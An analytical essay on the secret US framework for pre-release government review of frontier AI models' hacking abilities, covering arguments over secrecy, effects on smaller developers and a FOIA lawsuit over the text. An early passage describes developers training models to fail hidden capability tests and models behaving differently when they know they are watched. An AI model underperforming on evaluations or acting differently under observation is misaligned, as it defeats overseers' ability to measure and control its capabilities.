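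The Information reported that ONCD declined in October to produce key documents about the framework. ONCD cited legal exemptions, including the one for classified information, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the refusal letter. The national security defence that Mitchell reported in August had no named source. Most of the detailed arguments for secrecy have come from outside the government, some from its critics.

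The best reason for secrecy is that publishing the framework could help attackers. A serious hacking test might include software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and publishing it would reveal them to criminals. Hickok's point about adversaries studying the benchmark applies even to a test built on old flaws. Londoño also accepts that officials should withhold anything that would help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack.

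Publishing a test can also make it a less reliable measurement. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a model may have seen the answers to a public test. On most benchmarks, this inflates scores. Under this framework, a developer might prefer a low score, because a model below the threshold avoids review. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail those tasks while keeping its other hacking skills intact.

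Models may behave differently when they are being tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the difficulty of predicting real-world behaviour from tests of a model that knows it is being watched. A detailed public description of the government's tests could end up in the training data of later models and make the tests easier for them to recognise. The government therefore has a reason to be careful about publishing descriptions of its tests, as well as the test tasks.

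Confidentiality may also encourage companies to share more. A developer that finds an embarrassing weakness in its safeguards has little reason to volunteer it if the finding will soon be public, especially when it is preparing to sell shares. Since the framework is voluntary, the developer could decline to take part. Aviation partly supports this argument. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before releasing the reports. But people outside the system can still learn from the mistakes, and they know the rules NASA follows in collecting the reports.

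Finally, early access could give the United States an advantage over its rivals. Jen Roberts, one of the experts in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues), predicted that the order would give the country an edge in offensive cyber operations. If the NSA learns what a new model can do before China does, it has a few weeks to use that knowledge or prepare defences. Officials would have good reason to hide what they learned, but less reason to hide how long they may keep a model, since the June order already states the 30-day maximum.

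### Whether there is much to hide

A column in Semafor, headed "Reed's view", agrees that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and notes that nobody approves drugs or tests cars this way. But it argues that the government has no good method to hide ("there isn't a ball to hide yet"), because nobody fully understands how large language models work or knows whether people can completely control them. It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and engineering to become safe. For now, it argues, the framework's practical value is the head start it gives the government, which officials would want to keep private anyway.

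The column is right that no test can certify a general-purpose model as safe. It is less convincing about hacking, which is all the June order covers. Testers can put a model in a simulated company network and see whether it breaks in. They may underestimate a model that hides its abilities or needs better tools, but a successful break-in is evidence that the model can hack. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations by May, so the government had at least some testing methods to protect.

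If the methods are immature, the case for hiding them is weaker, because outsiders would have more mistakes to find. The column's own example also supports disclosure. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Commerce Department to investigate civil aviation accidents and make their causes public. Flying became safer partly because manufacturers and airlines could learn from one another's crashes.

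### What an attacker could use

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". To test his distinction part by part, the table covers provisions that the June order requires or that Axios reported, along with the tests and outcomes.

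| Part | Value to an attacker | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and unfixed software flaws | High, because they show what to exploit and what testers look for | Broad types of task |
| Exact score that makes a model covered | Low for a hacker, but useful to a developer trying to avoid review | A plain description of the capability |
| Storage sites and login systems | High for anyone trying to steal a model | The general security standard |
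| Definition of a covered model | Low | The full text, apart from any test details |
| Time limits and procedures | Low | The full text |
| Outcome of a review | High while a serious flaw remains unfixed, otherwise low | The outcome, delayed if necessary |

To judge whether officials treat companies consistently, outsiders most need the parts of the framework that are harmless to publish. Reporters have already revealed some of them, including the loose definition of a covered model and the exclusion of open models. An attacker would gain little from reading the official wording of either.

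Officials could reply that harmless details become revealing in combination. Knowing when a model enters review, where the government keeps it and which contractor guards it would help a thief more than any one of those facts. That's a good reason to withhold the location and the contractor's name, but it doesn't justify withholding an explanation of what happens when 30 days run out.

Disclosing which models are covered would rarely tell an attacker much, because developers often advertise their models' hacking skills anyway. Review outcomes are harder to publish safely. If officials announced that a model had failed because of a particular jailbreak, people would start trying it immediately. Officials could instead wait for a fix, or publish only that the review had led to changes.

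### Secret photographs, published scores

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has long kept test material secret while publishing the rules and results. It has tested face recognition software since 2000. In its current program, developers voluntarily send NIST their software, which NIST runs on its own computers using photographs the developers never see. Because developers can't train on those photographs, a good score is more likely to reflect real ability. NIST publishes the test plan, explains how it measures errors and reports results under each developer's name.

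The public has learned things from the published results that developers might have preferred to keep quiet. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using more than 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched pictures of two different people at higher rates when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white, often 10 to 100 times higher. Some algorithms did much better than others, so a police force or airport could use the results to choose between them. Critics could also examine NIST's method without seeing the test photographs.

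Face recognition developers kept submitting software to NIST even though it might publish embarrassing results. This weakens the argument that companies will take part only if their results stay secret. It doesn't refute the argument, because a good NIST score helps a face recognition company win customers, while a high score on a hacking test could lead to restrictions on an AI developer.

Face recognition results are also less dangerous to publish than hacking results. A criminal can do little by knowing that an algorithm makes more errors on some faces, but might benefit from a detailed account of which networks a model can break into. Officials would have to publish less about hacking tests, perhaps a broad capability level and the date of the review.

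The government has continued to work on AI tests that are at least partly public. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported in July that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October that Scale, an AI company, had published a test, developed through a government partnership, of models' risks in chemistry. Chemistry has both beneficial and harmful uses, so a published test in that field makes it harder to argue that officials must hide everything about how they assess dangerous capabilities, including the seven pages that set out the procedure.

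## What secrecy does to companies that were not briefed

The framework is voluntary, but most AI developers have to decide whether to join without seeing its terms. On the morning of the 4 August briefing, Semafor warned that companies not briefed could face a "complicated choice" about whether to opt in. Afterwards, it reported industry concern that these companies might not join because they knew too little about the framework. If they did not, the government would lose its early look at models from the developers it knows least about.

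### One company's choices

Suppose a company with 60 employees has trained a closed model that finds flaws in software and is about as good at hacking as the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The company was not invited to the White House and plans to release the model in six weeks.

The cheapest option is to ask for the terms, which takes little more than a lawyer's letter. The June order envisages developers asking the government whether a model is covered, and officials could show the company the framework at the same time. But the order sets no deadline for a reply, and in September Axios' sources still didn't know how a company should approach the government. If officials took three weeks to answer, the company would have only 21 days left for a review that can last 30. Officials would also learn from the request that the company suspects its model is dangerous, so releasing the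 model before they answered would look worse than releasing it without asking.

The company could instead volunteer the model without having seen the framework. Its lawyers could insist on a signed agreement before it handed over the weights, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had got better terms. A delay also hurts more when a company has only one product. If this one spends $3 million a month on staff and computing, a 30-day hold would cost it that much before counting lost sales, and more if the reported limit on employees' access applied to the company's own engineers.

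Semafor expected the framework to mirror the reviews already under way, which give some idea of the work involved. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington during the GPT-5.6 review, and Anthropic promised the government computing power for tests. A company with 60 employees might not be able to spare the staff or the computing power.

A company can legally release its model without review and faces no immediate penalty, but Commerce may restrict the model afterwards. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls the June action against Anthropic an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Anthropic survived nineteen days without Fable 5, but a startup might lose most of its customers in that time. Review offers little protection against this, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before release and Commerce still forced it offline.

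This company should probably ask, and should have done so months earlier. A developer whose model is far behind the leaders can reasonably release it without asking. Developers in between have the most difficulty because they can't tell whether officials would consider their models state-of-the-art. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody has a great understanding of what will put a model in the penalty box. Publishing the framework would let the small company work from the same text as OpenAI, though it wouldn't make vague wording clearer.

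### What the briefed companies gained

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* treats review as a compliance cost that a company can plan for if it knows the parameters. A briefed developer can leave time for the review in its launch schedule and prepare secure storage and access logs.

The Washington Examiner article goes further, arguing that America can't win an AI race by giving the rules to some competitors and leaving the rest to guess. It says a handful of large companies will know the standards and can "act accordingly". That probably overstates what those companies learned on 4 August, because no report of the briefing mentions officials showing anyone the classified hacking test. A leading company might still learn more about the test privately.

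OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also contributed to the draft. The one concession reporters have linked to them, the freedom to continue A/B testing, would also help small developers if they knew about it. But these companies have large legal and security teams, and may not have considered what a smaller one would need, such as help paying for secure storage.

Companies that complete a review can also mention it to customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had done its "standard testing process" with the government, Fortune (2026) reported. He called this "a very good partnership" but declined to explain the process. In July, Google announced that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini. A bank comparing Astra with a startup's model might find Brockman's remark reassuring, even though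 the bank couldn't learn what the testers did. It is reasonable to worry that customers will choose models on this basis, although no evidence has emerged that they do.

Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs fear customers will settle on closed models they regard as "government-approved", but she didn't name any of the labs. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which companies steer the rules in their own favour. No AI developer signed it. Small developers may be reluctant to criticize officials who could restrict their models, although some founders have gone on record in court, including Rothrock (2026) in *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*.

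Techdirt describes Trump's framework as significantly worse for small companies than Biden's plan was, and notes the irony that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited a "little tech agenda" to justify supporting Trump over Biden. Andreessen Horowitz also invests in OpenAI, so it has interests in both small and large companies.

### Thierer's charge of licensing

Adam Thierer's phrase "de facto licensing regime" implies that companies would not only have unequal information but would also, in effect, need permission to operate. He also told Semafor that the scheme looked set to be more "burdensome" and more arbitrary than Biden's approach.

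President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so any developer could work out whether the rule applied to it. Thierer therefore has good reason to call the new scheme more arbitrary. It is harder to establish that the scheme is "burdensome", because companies can legally ignore it and Thierer was making a prediction.

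Conner reaches a similar conclusion from the left. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that officials now set the standards and decide who gets a model early and when its developer may release it. This describes OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 fairly well. Reporters have found no case of officials holding back a small developer's model, so for smaller companies the charge is still mostly a warning. The warning is serious because licensing protects established companies most when newcomers can't find out how to qualify.

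### The administration's "many more" companies

The unnamed official was responding to complaints about favouring the three leading labs when he or she told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. Forlini said smaller companies attended the briefing, which gives the claim some support. The Information reported that in May ONCD had briefed the startup Reflection AI on the planned order alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, with cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks also present.

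However, the May briefing came before the framework existed, and "engaging" with a company doesn't necessarily mean showing it the text. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the administration's conversations. The official's statement rebuts the claim that only three companies had a say, but it doesn't help companies that are still waiting to be invited.

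The Next Web suggests that briefing open-source developers would resolve most of the complaint about competition. Briefings would help those developers, but officials would have to keep finding and inviting new companies, including ones unknown in Washington, whereas a public document would reach them all at once.

### Companies outside the framework

Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. This is the best argument that secrecy does little harm to most of the industry. A startup that builds an accounting assistant on someone else's model has nothing to submit, so secrecy about a hacking review affects it little as a developer.

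That reply is weaker for the 60-person company. If the Wall Street Journal's account of the definition is right, a small developer that specializes in hacking could qualify even if its model is mediocre at everything else. A developer outside the framework today could also come under it with its next model, and would want to know the terms before planning the launch.

The exclusion of open models helps some small developers and may hurt others, and Nolan reported both views. A lab that is trying to catch up can publish an open model without waiting for a review. But companies that work with open models don't know whether they could submit one voluntarily, and they may lose customers to closed models that the government has tested. Officials also planned to include open models once they became capable enough, so a lab that started training one in August couldn't be sure of avoiding review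 when it finished.

Large companies also gain from the exclusion, including Nvidia, which attended the briefing and is a leading American developer of open models. But the exclusion suggests that not every company that helped with the draft got what it wanted. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times report, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, many of which publish open models. The framework does not include those restrictions.

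Some experts think Chinese developers benefit most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, said excluding open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". A closed American model might spend up to 30 days in review while a Chinese competitor launches at once. That delay can matter because the competition is close. Quartz (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark in July. But adding open models to the framework wouldn't remove the Chinese advantage, because a voluntary review would slow only American developers.

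### The list of about 100 organisations

Companies that use AI models without developing them don't know how to get early access. De Mooy's figure of about 100 organisations with such access most likely comes from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 26 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework. In it, Lutnick allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which quotes the letter, reports "more than 100 US institutions", including major companies and government agencies. By late July, Quartz was referring to "roughly 100 approved organizations".

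The number therefore refers to an export control exemption for one model, not to the framework's trusted partners. The exemption mattered for only four days, because Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. During those days, companies not on the list still faced licensing restrictions, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear which companies the government would select.

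GDN Online's source said that many of the approved companies belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its Mythos models, and that the programme had about 100 members. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a higher total of roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 more from June. The new partners came from more than fifteen countries, so a list of American institutions would have left many of them out.

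According to Anthropic, the initial partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about two months. When a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, organisations without access benefit once they install the update, but they can't use the model to search their own systems. A small cybersecurity firm without access loses more, because competitors with access can offer customers a search it can't match.

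Who decides which organisations get access is disputed. In July CNBC reported that Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would give the White House control over the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats that report and includes an official's denial that the government approves AI releases. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November, offers the model to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists through the company's own "trusted access programs". Applicants can learn from the page whom to ask, but not whether officials can veto them.

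The wait may be short for ordinary uses. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak organisations first and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, with no date for wider access.

Academic researchers who can't get onto these lists have to rely more on open models, which they can modify and study freely. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Venkatasubramanian said losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". He was talking about a possible ban, which would harm that work far more than the framework would, because the framework doesn't restrict open models.

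## The lawsuit to obtain the text

Officials could ignore requests for the framework from companies that the White House had not briefed. A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) is harder to ignore, because a judge can order an agency to release a record that it has no legal ground to withhold. Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the framework on 7 August, three days after the briefing, and sued on 1 September. By the end of October, it had descriptions of thirty secret records, including the framework, but none of the framework's text.

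### Six requests to four agencies

The group sent nearly identical letters to ONCD, the Treasury, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the framework's complete text, and for records identifying the companies that were taking part or had been invited or considered, and the law that officials relied on. It asked for the same three things about GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

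The group also prepared for a refusal in its letters. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so the group asked for any parts that could be released this way. It also asked for a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, in which an agency describes each record it withholds and gives its legal grounds. For any document that mixed secret and harmless material, the group asked how much was secret and how it was spread through the text.

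An agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. Protect Democracy asked for faster treatment, which the Act offers to organisations that mainly distribute information to the public and can show that the matter is urgent. Agencies must decide within ten days whether to grant it. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a sworn statement by one of the group's lawyers, ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records". The main record was seven pages long, and ONCD had shown it to company staff less than two weeks earlier.

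OSTP said it couldn't accept a request sent as an email attachment and asked the group to paste its text into a message instead. The Treasury and BIS had not acknowledged the requests when the group sued.

### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

GOLD EAGLE is the clearinghouse that Section 2 of the June order told the Treasury to form with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse coordinates how its members find, confirm and fix software flaws. AI models can report flaws faster than people can repair them, so somebody has to decide which to fix first.

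The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July with a short press release. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the release described the clearinghouse as already taking in and prioritizing flaws, but named no participating companies, terms or legal authority. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that by September the clearinghouse was running on VINCE, a platform for reporting software flaws, rather than on the broader system officials had described in July. Commentators doubted that the Treasury had the authority to coordinate the work and that CERT/CC, the computer emergency team behind the platform, could handle the number of reports AI would generate. They also worried that hackers would target a single store of reported flaws.

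The clearinghouse and the framework are separate schemes, but they would overlap if, as CNBC reported, officials used GOLD EAGLE to control early access to some models.

The lawsuit's clearest deadline also came from GOLD EAGLE. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some of the lawsuits they risk by sharing details of security flaws. Those protections had lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A senior official told reporters at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy argued that Congress should know how the clearinghouse worked before voting on the protections. It also pointed out that the 2015 law doesn't authorize anyone to set up a clearinghouse.

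### The complaint and the request for an injunction

The group filed *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, No. 1:26-cv-03064, in the federal district court in Washington against the four agencies that had received its letters. It did not sue the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security, which also helped design the framework, so the case doesn't cover any records they hold.

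In its complaint, the group claims that the agencies unlawfully failed to speed up the requests and unlawfully failed to release the records. The second claim was premature. By the group's own calculation, ONCD, BIS and the Treasury had until 4 September to answer under the ordinary deadline, and OSTP had received a request in the form it wanted only a week before the suit. The case therefore depended at first on whether the matter was urgent.

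Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order a complete search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records, with a Vaughn index, by 30 September. A preliminary injunction is an order made before the judge decides the whole case. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) concedes that such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, but argues that judges have granted them when records would soon be useless, such as documents about a census that were needed before the count ended. Besides the vote on the 2015 law, it cites the pace of AI development. New models were going through review every few weeks or months, so records released late would describe how officials had treated models that had already been replaced.

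In one of the lawsuit's precedents, *Center for Public Integrity v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2020), which concerned military aid to Ukraine, the same court had ordered the department to release all non-exempt material by 20 December 2019. The department produced 292 pages, but the order didn't settle what it could black out. If Protect Democracy had won its injunction, it might only have received a refusal sooner.

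### Six sworn statements

To show that delay would do harm, the group filed declarations from its own lawyer and five outsiders.

Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, which sells AI litigation software to lawyers. His account is the most concrete because he lost access to Fable 5 without warning on 12 June, with four large projects under way. Legion sued the government on 23 June and dropped the case after Commerce lifted the restrictions. Rothrock says he now has to decide whether to take engineers off product development to build backup systems, without knowing what might trigger another shutdown. Legion's other developers are all in Canada, so another ban on foreign nationals would shut them out. He had also filed his own FOIA requests in June, and the first agency to answer took 58 days to tell him it would not expedite his request.

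Commerce used export law to shut off Fable 5 weeks before the framework was finished. Rothrock might learn from the framework's text which models the government reviews, but probably not when Commerce will next use its export powers.

Two investors described a different problem, the difficulty of planning without the text. Tom Chavez, whose firm super{set} creates startups, was about to finance two new AI companies and said he was making such decisions "blind". Griff Bohm's firm, Juniper Ventures, backs companies that test and certify AI systems. Bohm wants the text so that those companies can build their products around it, and he warns that they will lose a development cycle if they guess wrong. He supports government review before release, so his complaint is hard to dismiss as opposition to regulation.

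Josh Becker, a California state senator, said his colleagues were considering a bill on AI standards, SB 813, without being able to check whether it conflicted with the federal framework. "The Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see", he wrote. His argument is a good one for future sessions, but it was a poor reason for urgency on 1 September because California's constitution bars the legislature from passing most bills after 31 August in even-numbered years. Unless SB 813 qualified for an exception, the records could no longer affect the vote.

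*Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) described how the secrecy affected journalism. Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, the magazine that published De Mooy's five questions. His reporters couldn't check officials' statements against the framework, and sources who had seen it were under pressure to keep it confidential. The magazine wanted to investigate whether the administration had favoured insiders or benefactors, though Hendrix said he was not asserting that it had.

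### A redacted release and a narrower request

OSTP was the first agency to produce documents. The 132 pages it released were almost entirely blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, a post by the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026). He learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

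On 15 September, the day Marcus published his post, the group narrowed its request in a joint report to the court. Bot Mutiny lists the four categories that remained:

- the framework's text
- records given to AI companies that set out the terms of taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the framework's trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for both schemes

So the group stopped asking which AI companies had joined the framework or been invited to, probably hoping for a quicker answer on the rest of its request. The Information describes a September agreement between the group and the administration, which may explain why there is no known ruling on the injunction.

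ONCD answered on behalf of all four agencies on 30 October, a month after the date the group had asked for. It said the agencies were withholding every record in full and could not reasonably separate any part for release.

### What the index reveals

The letter came with a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's account of it covers 30 records, totalling 60 pages.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
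|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and one Commerce letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The last row shows that officials were naming trusted partners by 25 June, 36 days before the date on the framework. The index describes these partners as cleared for access to "a covered model", although the order had given officials until 1 August to set the threshold for one. Officials may already have settled on a threshold, or whoever compiled the index may have applied the term afterwards.

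The first date also fits the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter restoring some access to Mythos 5, both on 26 June. His letter is probably the one Commerce letter in the index. The records continue until 17 September and total 28 messages, about one every three days. Choosing partners seems to have been routine work for officials before and after they finished the framework.

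In the index, the government also describes messages from officials to AI companies identifying partners it had "cleared". That fits Sam Altman's account of customer-by-customer approval better than a White House official's denial in July that OpenAI needed permission to release GPT-5.6. According to the index, the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD, so developers probably proposed customers and officials chose among them. The July official might reply that approving a model's first users is different from permitting its release, but the distinction would have mattered little to OpenAI during the thirteen days when only approved users had GPT-5.6.

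The search for legal authority found one document, the draft order of 24 May. It includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. Trump signed the order nine days later. If no other document exists, four agencies ran both schemes all summer with no later record of their legal basis. The Justice Department might hold a fuller opinion, but Protect Democracy did not sue that department.

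The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the Department of Homeland Security may have the terms. Protect Democracy could also argue that the agencies didn't search properly, which is a separate claim under FOIA.

### Exemption 1 and the "unclassified" framework

The government claims three exemptions for the framework and needs only one to hold for each passage. Courts are most reluctant to second-guess Exemption 1, which covers information that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.

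It is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark to Axios on 3 August that unclassified things need not go to everyone. If the framework was unclassified then, someone must have classified it later. Agencies may do that, but once a FOIA request arrives, Executive Order 13526, President Obama's 2009 order on classification, requires them to classify each record individually, with the personal participation or under the direction of the agency's head, its deputy head or a designated senior official. Protect Democracy's request arrived four days after the remark, so unless someone classified the framework in between, the government should be able to name a senior official who approved the decision.

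The government can reply that an anonymous official's remark doesn't determine whether a document is classified. Case law helps the government here, because in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990) the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency loses the protection for classified information only if it has officially made the same specific information public. The August remark revealed nothing about the framework's contents. Judges also give substantial weight to officials' sworn statements about harm to national security. The remark is therefore unlikely to force disclosure by itself, but it gives the judge a good reason to ask who classified the framework and when.

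Protect Democracy wrote in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information", because it believed the framework was unclassified. If a court finds that officials classified the framework properly, the government can use that statement against the group.

The refusal letter's wording is odd as well. It warns that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The 2009 order has three levels of classification, each tied to a degree of harm:

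| Level | Harm expected from disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

"Grave damage" does not match the wording for any classification level. It is closest to Top Secret, which would be a surprising level for a document that officials had let staff from at least six companies read. The government will probably answer that a covering letter does not classify anything, and that the court should look at the document's markings and a sworn explanation. That answer is probably good enough in law, but a lawyer copying the level from a properly marked document would be unlikely to get the phrase wrong.

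Officials' conduct in August is harder to dismiss. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that they had planned a public event to promote the framework. Such an event would have been difficult if every sentence of the framework was too dangerous to release, although officials could have described it in general terms, as people do at public events about other secret programs.

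The government also claims Exemption 1 for the partner lists, which it sent to private companies, mostly by email. Officials are not allowed to send classified information over ordinary email, but the companies may have had cleared staff and secure systems, or officials may have classified the lists afterwards. A defender of the claim could argue that the names are harmless individually but together show which banks and utilities have the best defensive tools, and therefore which do not. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a compilation for that kind of reason. This argument would be stronger for the lists than for the framework.

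If the Commerce letter is Lutnick's, Fortune and Semafor have already quoted from it. A leak doesn't cancel an exemption, but it is hard to see how the sentences they printed could still endanger national security.

### Exemption 5 and finished policies

Exemption 5 covers communications within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The letter cites three privileges that allow this. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, the deliberative process privilege protects discussion leading to a decision, and the presidential communications privilege protects material that the president or close White House advisers receive or request in order to make decisions.

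The government has a fairly easy case for withholding the draft order, because the draft predates the decision and contains legal advice. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold an Office of Legal Counsel opinion written for the FBI, because the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own policy.

The framework is much harder to withhold. The Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) that the deliberative privilege protects the debate before a decision but not the agency's final policy, because agencies could otherwise govern by secret law. The White House had called the framework complete, and officials presented it to the companies that were supposed to use it. An agency usually has to show who wrote a document, who received it and how it helped officials deliberate, according to the legal research company Alexi's summary of recent rulings.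 Officials would have trouble explaining how a framework they showed to companies after finishing it had helped them deliberate.

The government could say that the framework wasn't finished, because it would change as the technology changed. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court protected from disclosure draft opinions that turned out to be an agency's last word on a proposal, because the agency had not treated them as its settled position. But almost any policy may change later, and if that were enough to make a policy deliberative, agencies would rarely have to publish one.

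The presidential communications privilege is more promising for the government, because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023) is a close precedent. It concerned plans that, like the framework, agencies had written because an executive order required them. The agencies withheld the plans in full, and a White House lawyer swore that the president's advisers had used them to prepare advice for him. The court accepted the privilege claim.

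Those plans went to the White House to inform the president. The framework also went to companies that would have to follow it, which makes it more like the document in *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013). In that case the same court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because the White House had distributed it widely as a policy for agencies to carry out. The judge warned against governing by secret law. Protect Democracy would have to persuade a court that the framework is a set of instructions and not advice. The framework's title, which includes the words "for Covered Models", helps that argument a little.

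### Whether showing it to companies matters

The government showed the framework to Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, so calling it secret is hard to defend as fair. The legal effect of that disclosure depends on which exemption the government claims.

The briefing alone does not put the text in the public domain for the purposes of Exemption 1, because attendees could not take copies. But unless everyone in the room had a clearance, either the framework was unclassified on 4 August or officials broke classification rules.

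The briefing does more to weaken the case for withholding the text under Exemption 5. The appeals court held in *In re Sealed Case* (1997) that the White House had given up its privileges over the specific documents it voluntarily showed to outsiders, but not over related papers. The exemption also covers only communications within or between agencies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal advice, because the tribes were seeking water for themselves at others' expense. AI companies have at least as strong an interest in the rules for reviewing their own models.

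The briefing probably hurts the government's Exemption 5 claim more than anything else officials did, because by 4 August the companies were learning the rules rather than helping to write them. Officials might describe the companies as consultants. Courts sometimes treat outside experts as part of an agency when it asks for their advice, and the June order told officials to work "with AI developers". That argument would apply better to the draft that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited in July than to the finished version.

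### Exemptions 3 and 4

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, which also protects companies in GOLD EAGLE. Under that law, information that someone shares with the government stays confidential if it describes signs of a cyber threat, such as a newly discovered flaw, or measures for defending against one.

Neither obviously describes the framework, which the government wrote and then showed to companies. Officials could argue that some of its security provisions repeat defensive measures the companies had suggested. This might justify blacking out a paragraph on how to store a model, but not one on how long officials may keep the model. The law's expiry on 30 September shouldn't matter, because its protections continue for information shared before then, and all thirty records predate it.

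Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtains from a company or other outsider. The government claims it only for the partner lists, where its claim is strong. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such information is confidential if its owner normally keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. Companies often keep their customer lists private. Protect Democracy could still argue that the decision to approve a customer is the government's own information, even if the customer's name belongs to the developer. It might then get the dates and the number of approvals, with the names removed.

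The government did not claim Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets, for the framework. This suggests that the seven pages contain no company's trade secrets, or none that officials considered worth citing.

### What a judge could do

The government has to prove that the framework falls under the FOIA exemptions it cites, and the judge decides without deferring to the agency's reading of the law. In most such cases, the agency files sworn statements and asks the judge to rule in its favor without a trial. The judge can also read the disputed records privately, which is practical here because the framework is short enough to read in a few minutes.

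The claim that officials can't release even one sentence looks like the weakest part of the refusal. The published June order already includes the 30-day maximum, the purpose of early access and the list of subjects the framework had to cover. The framework presumably repeats some of this, and repeating a public fact can't damage national security. A judge who upheld every exemption in principle might still order ONCD to release those passages, although readers would learn the least from them.

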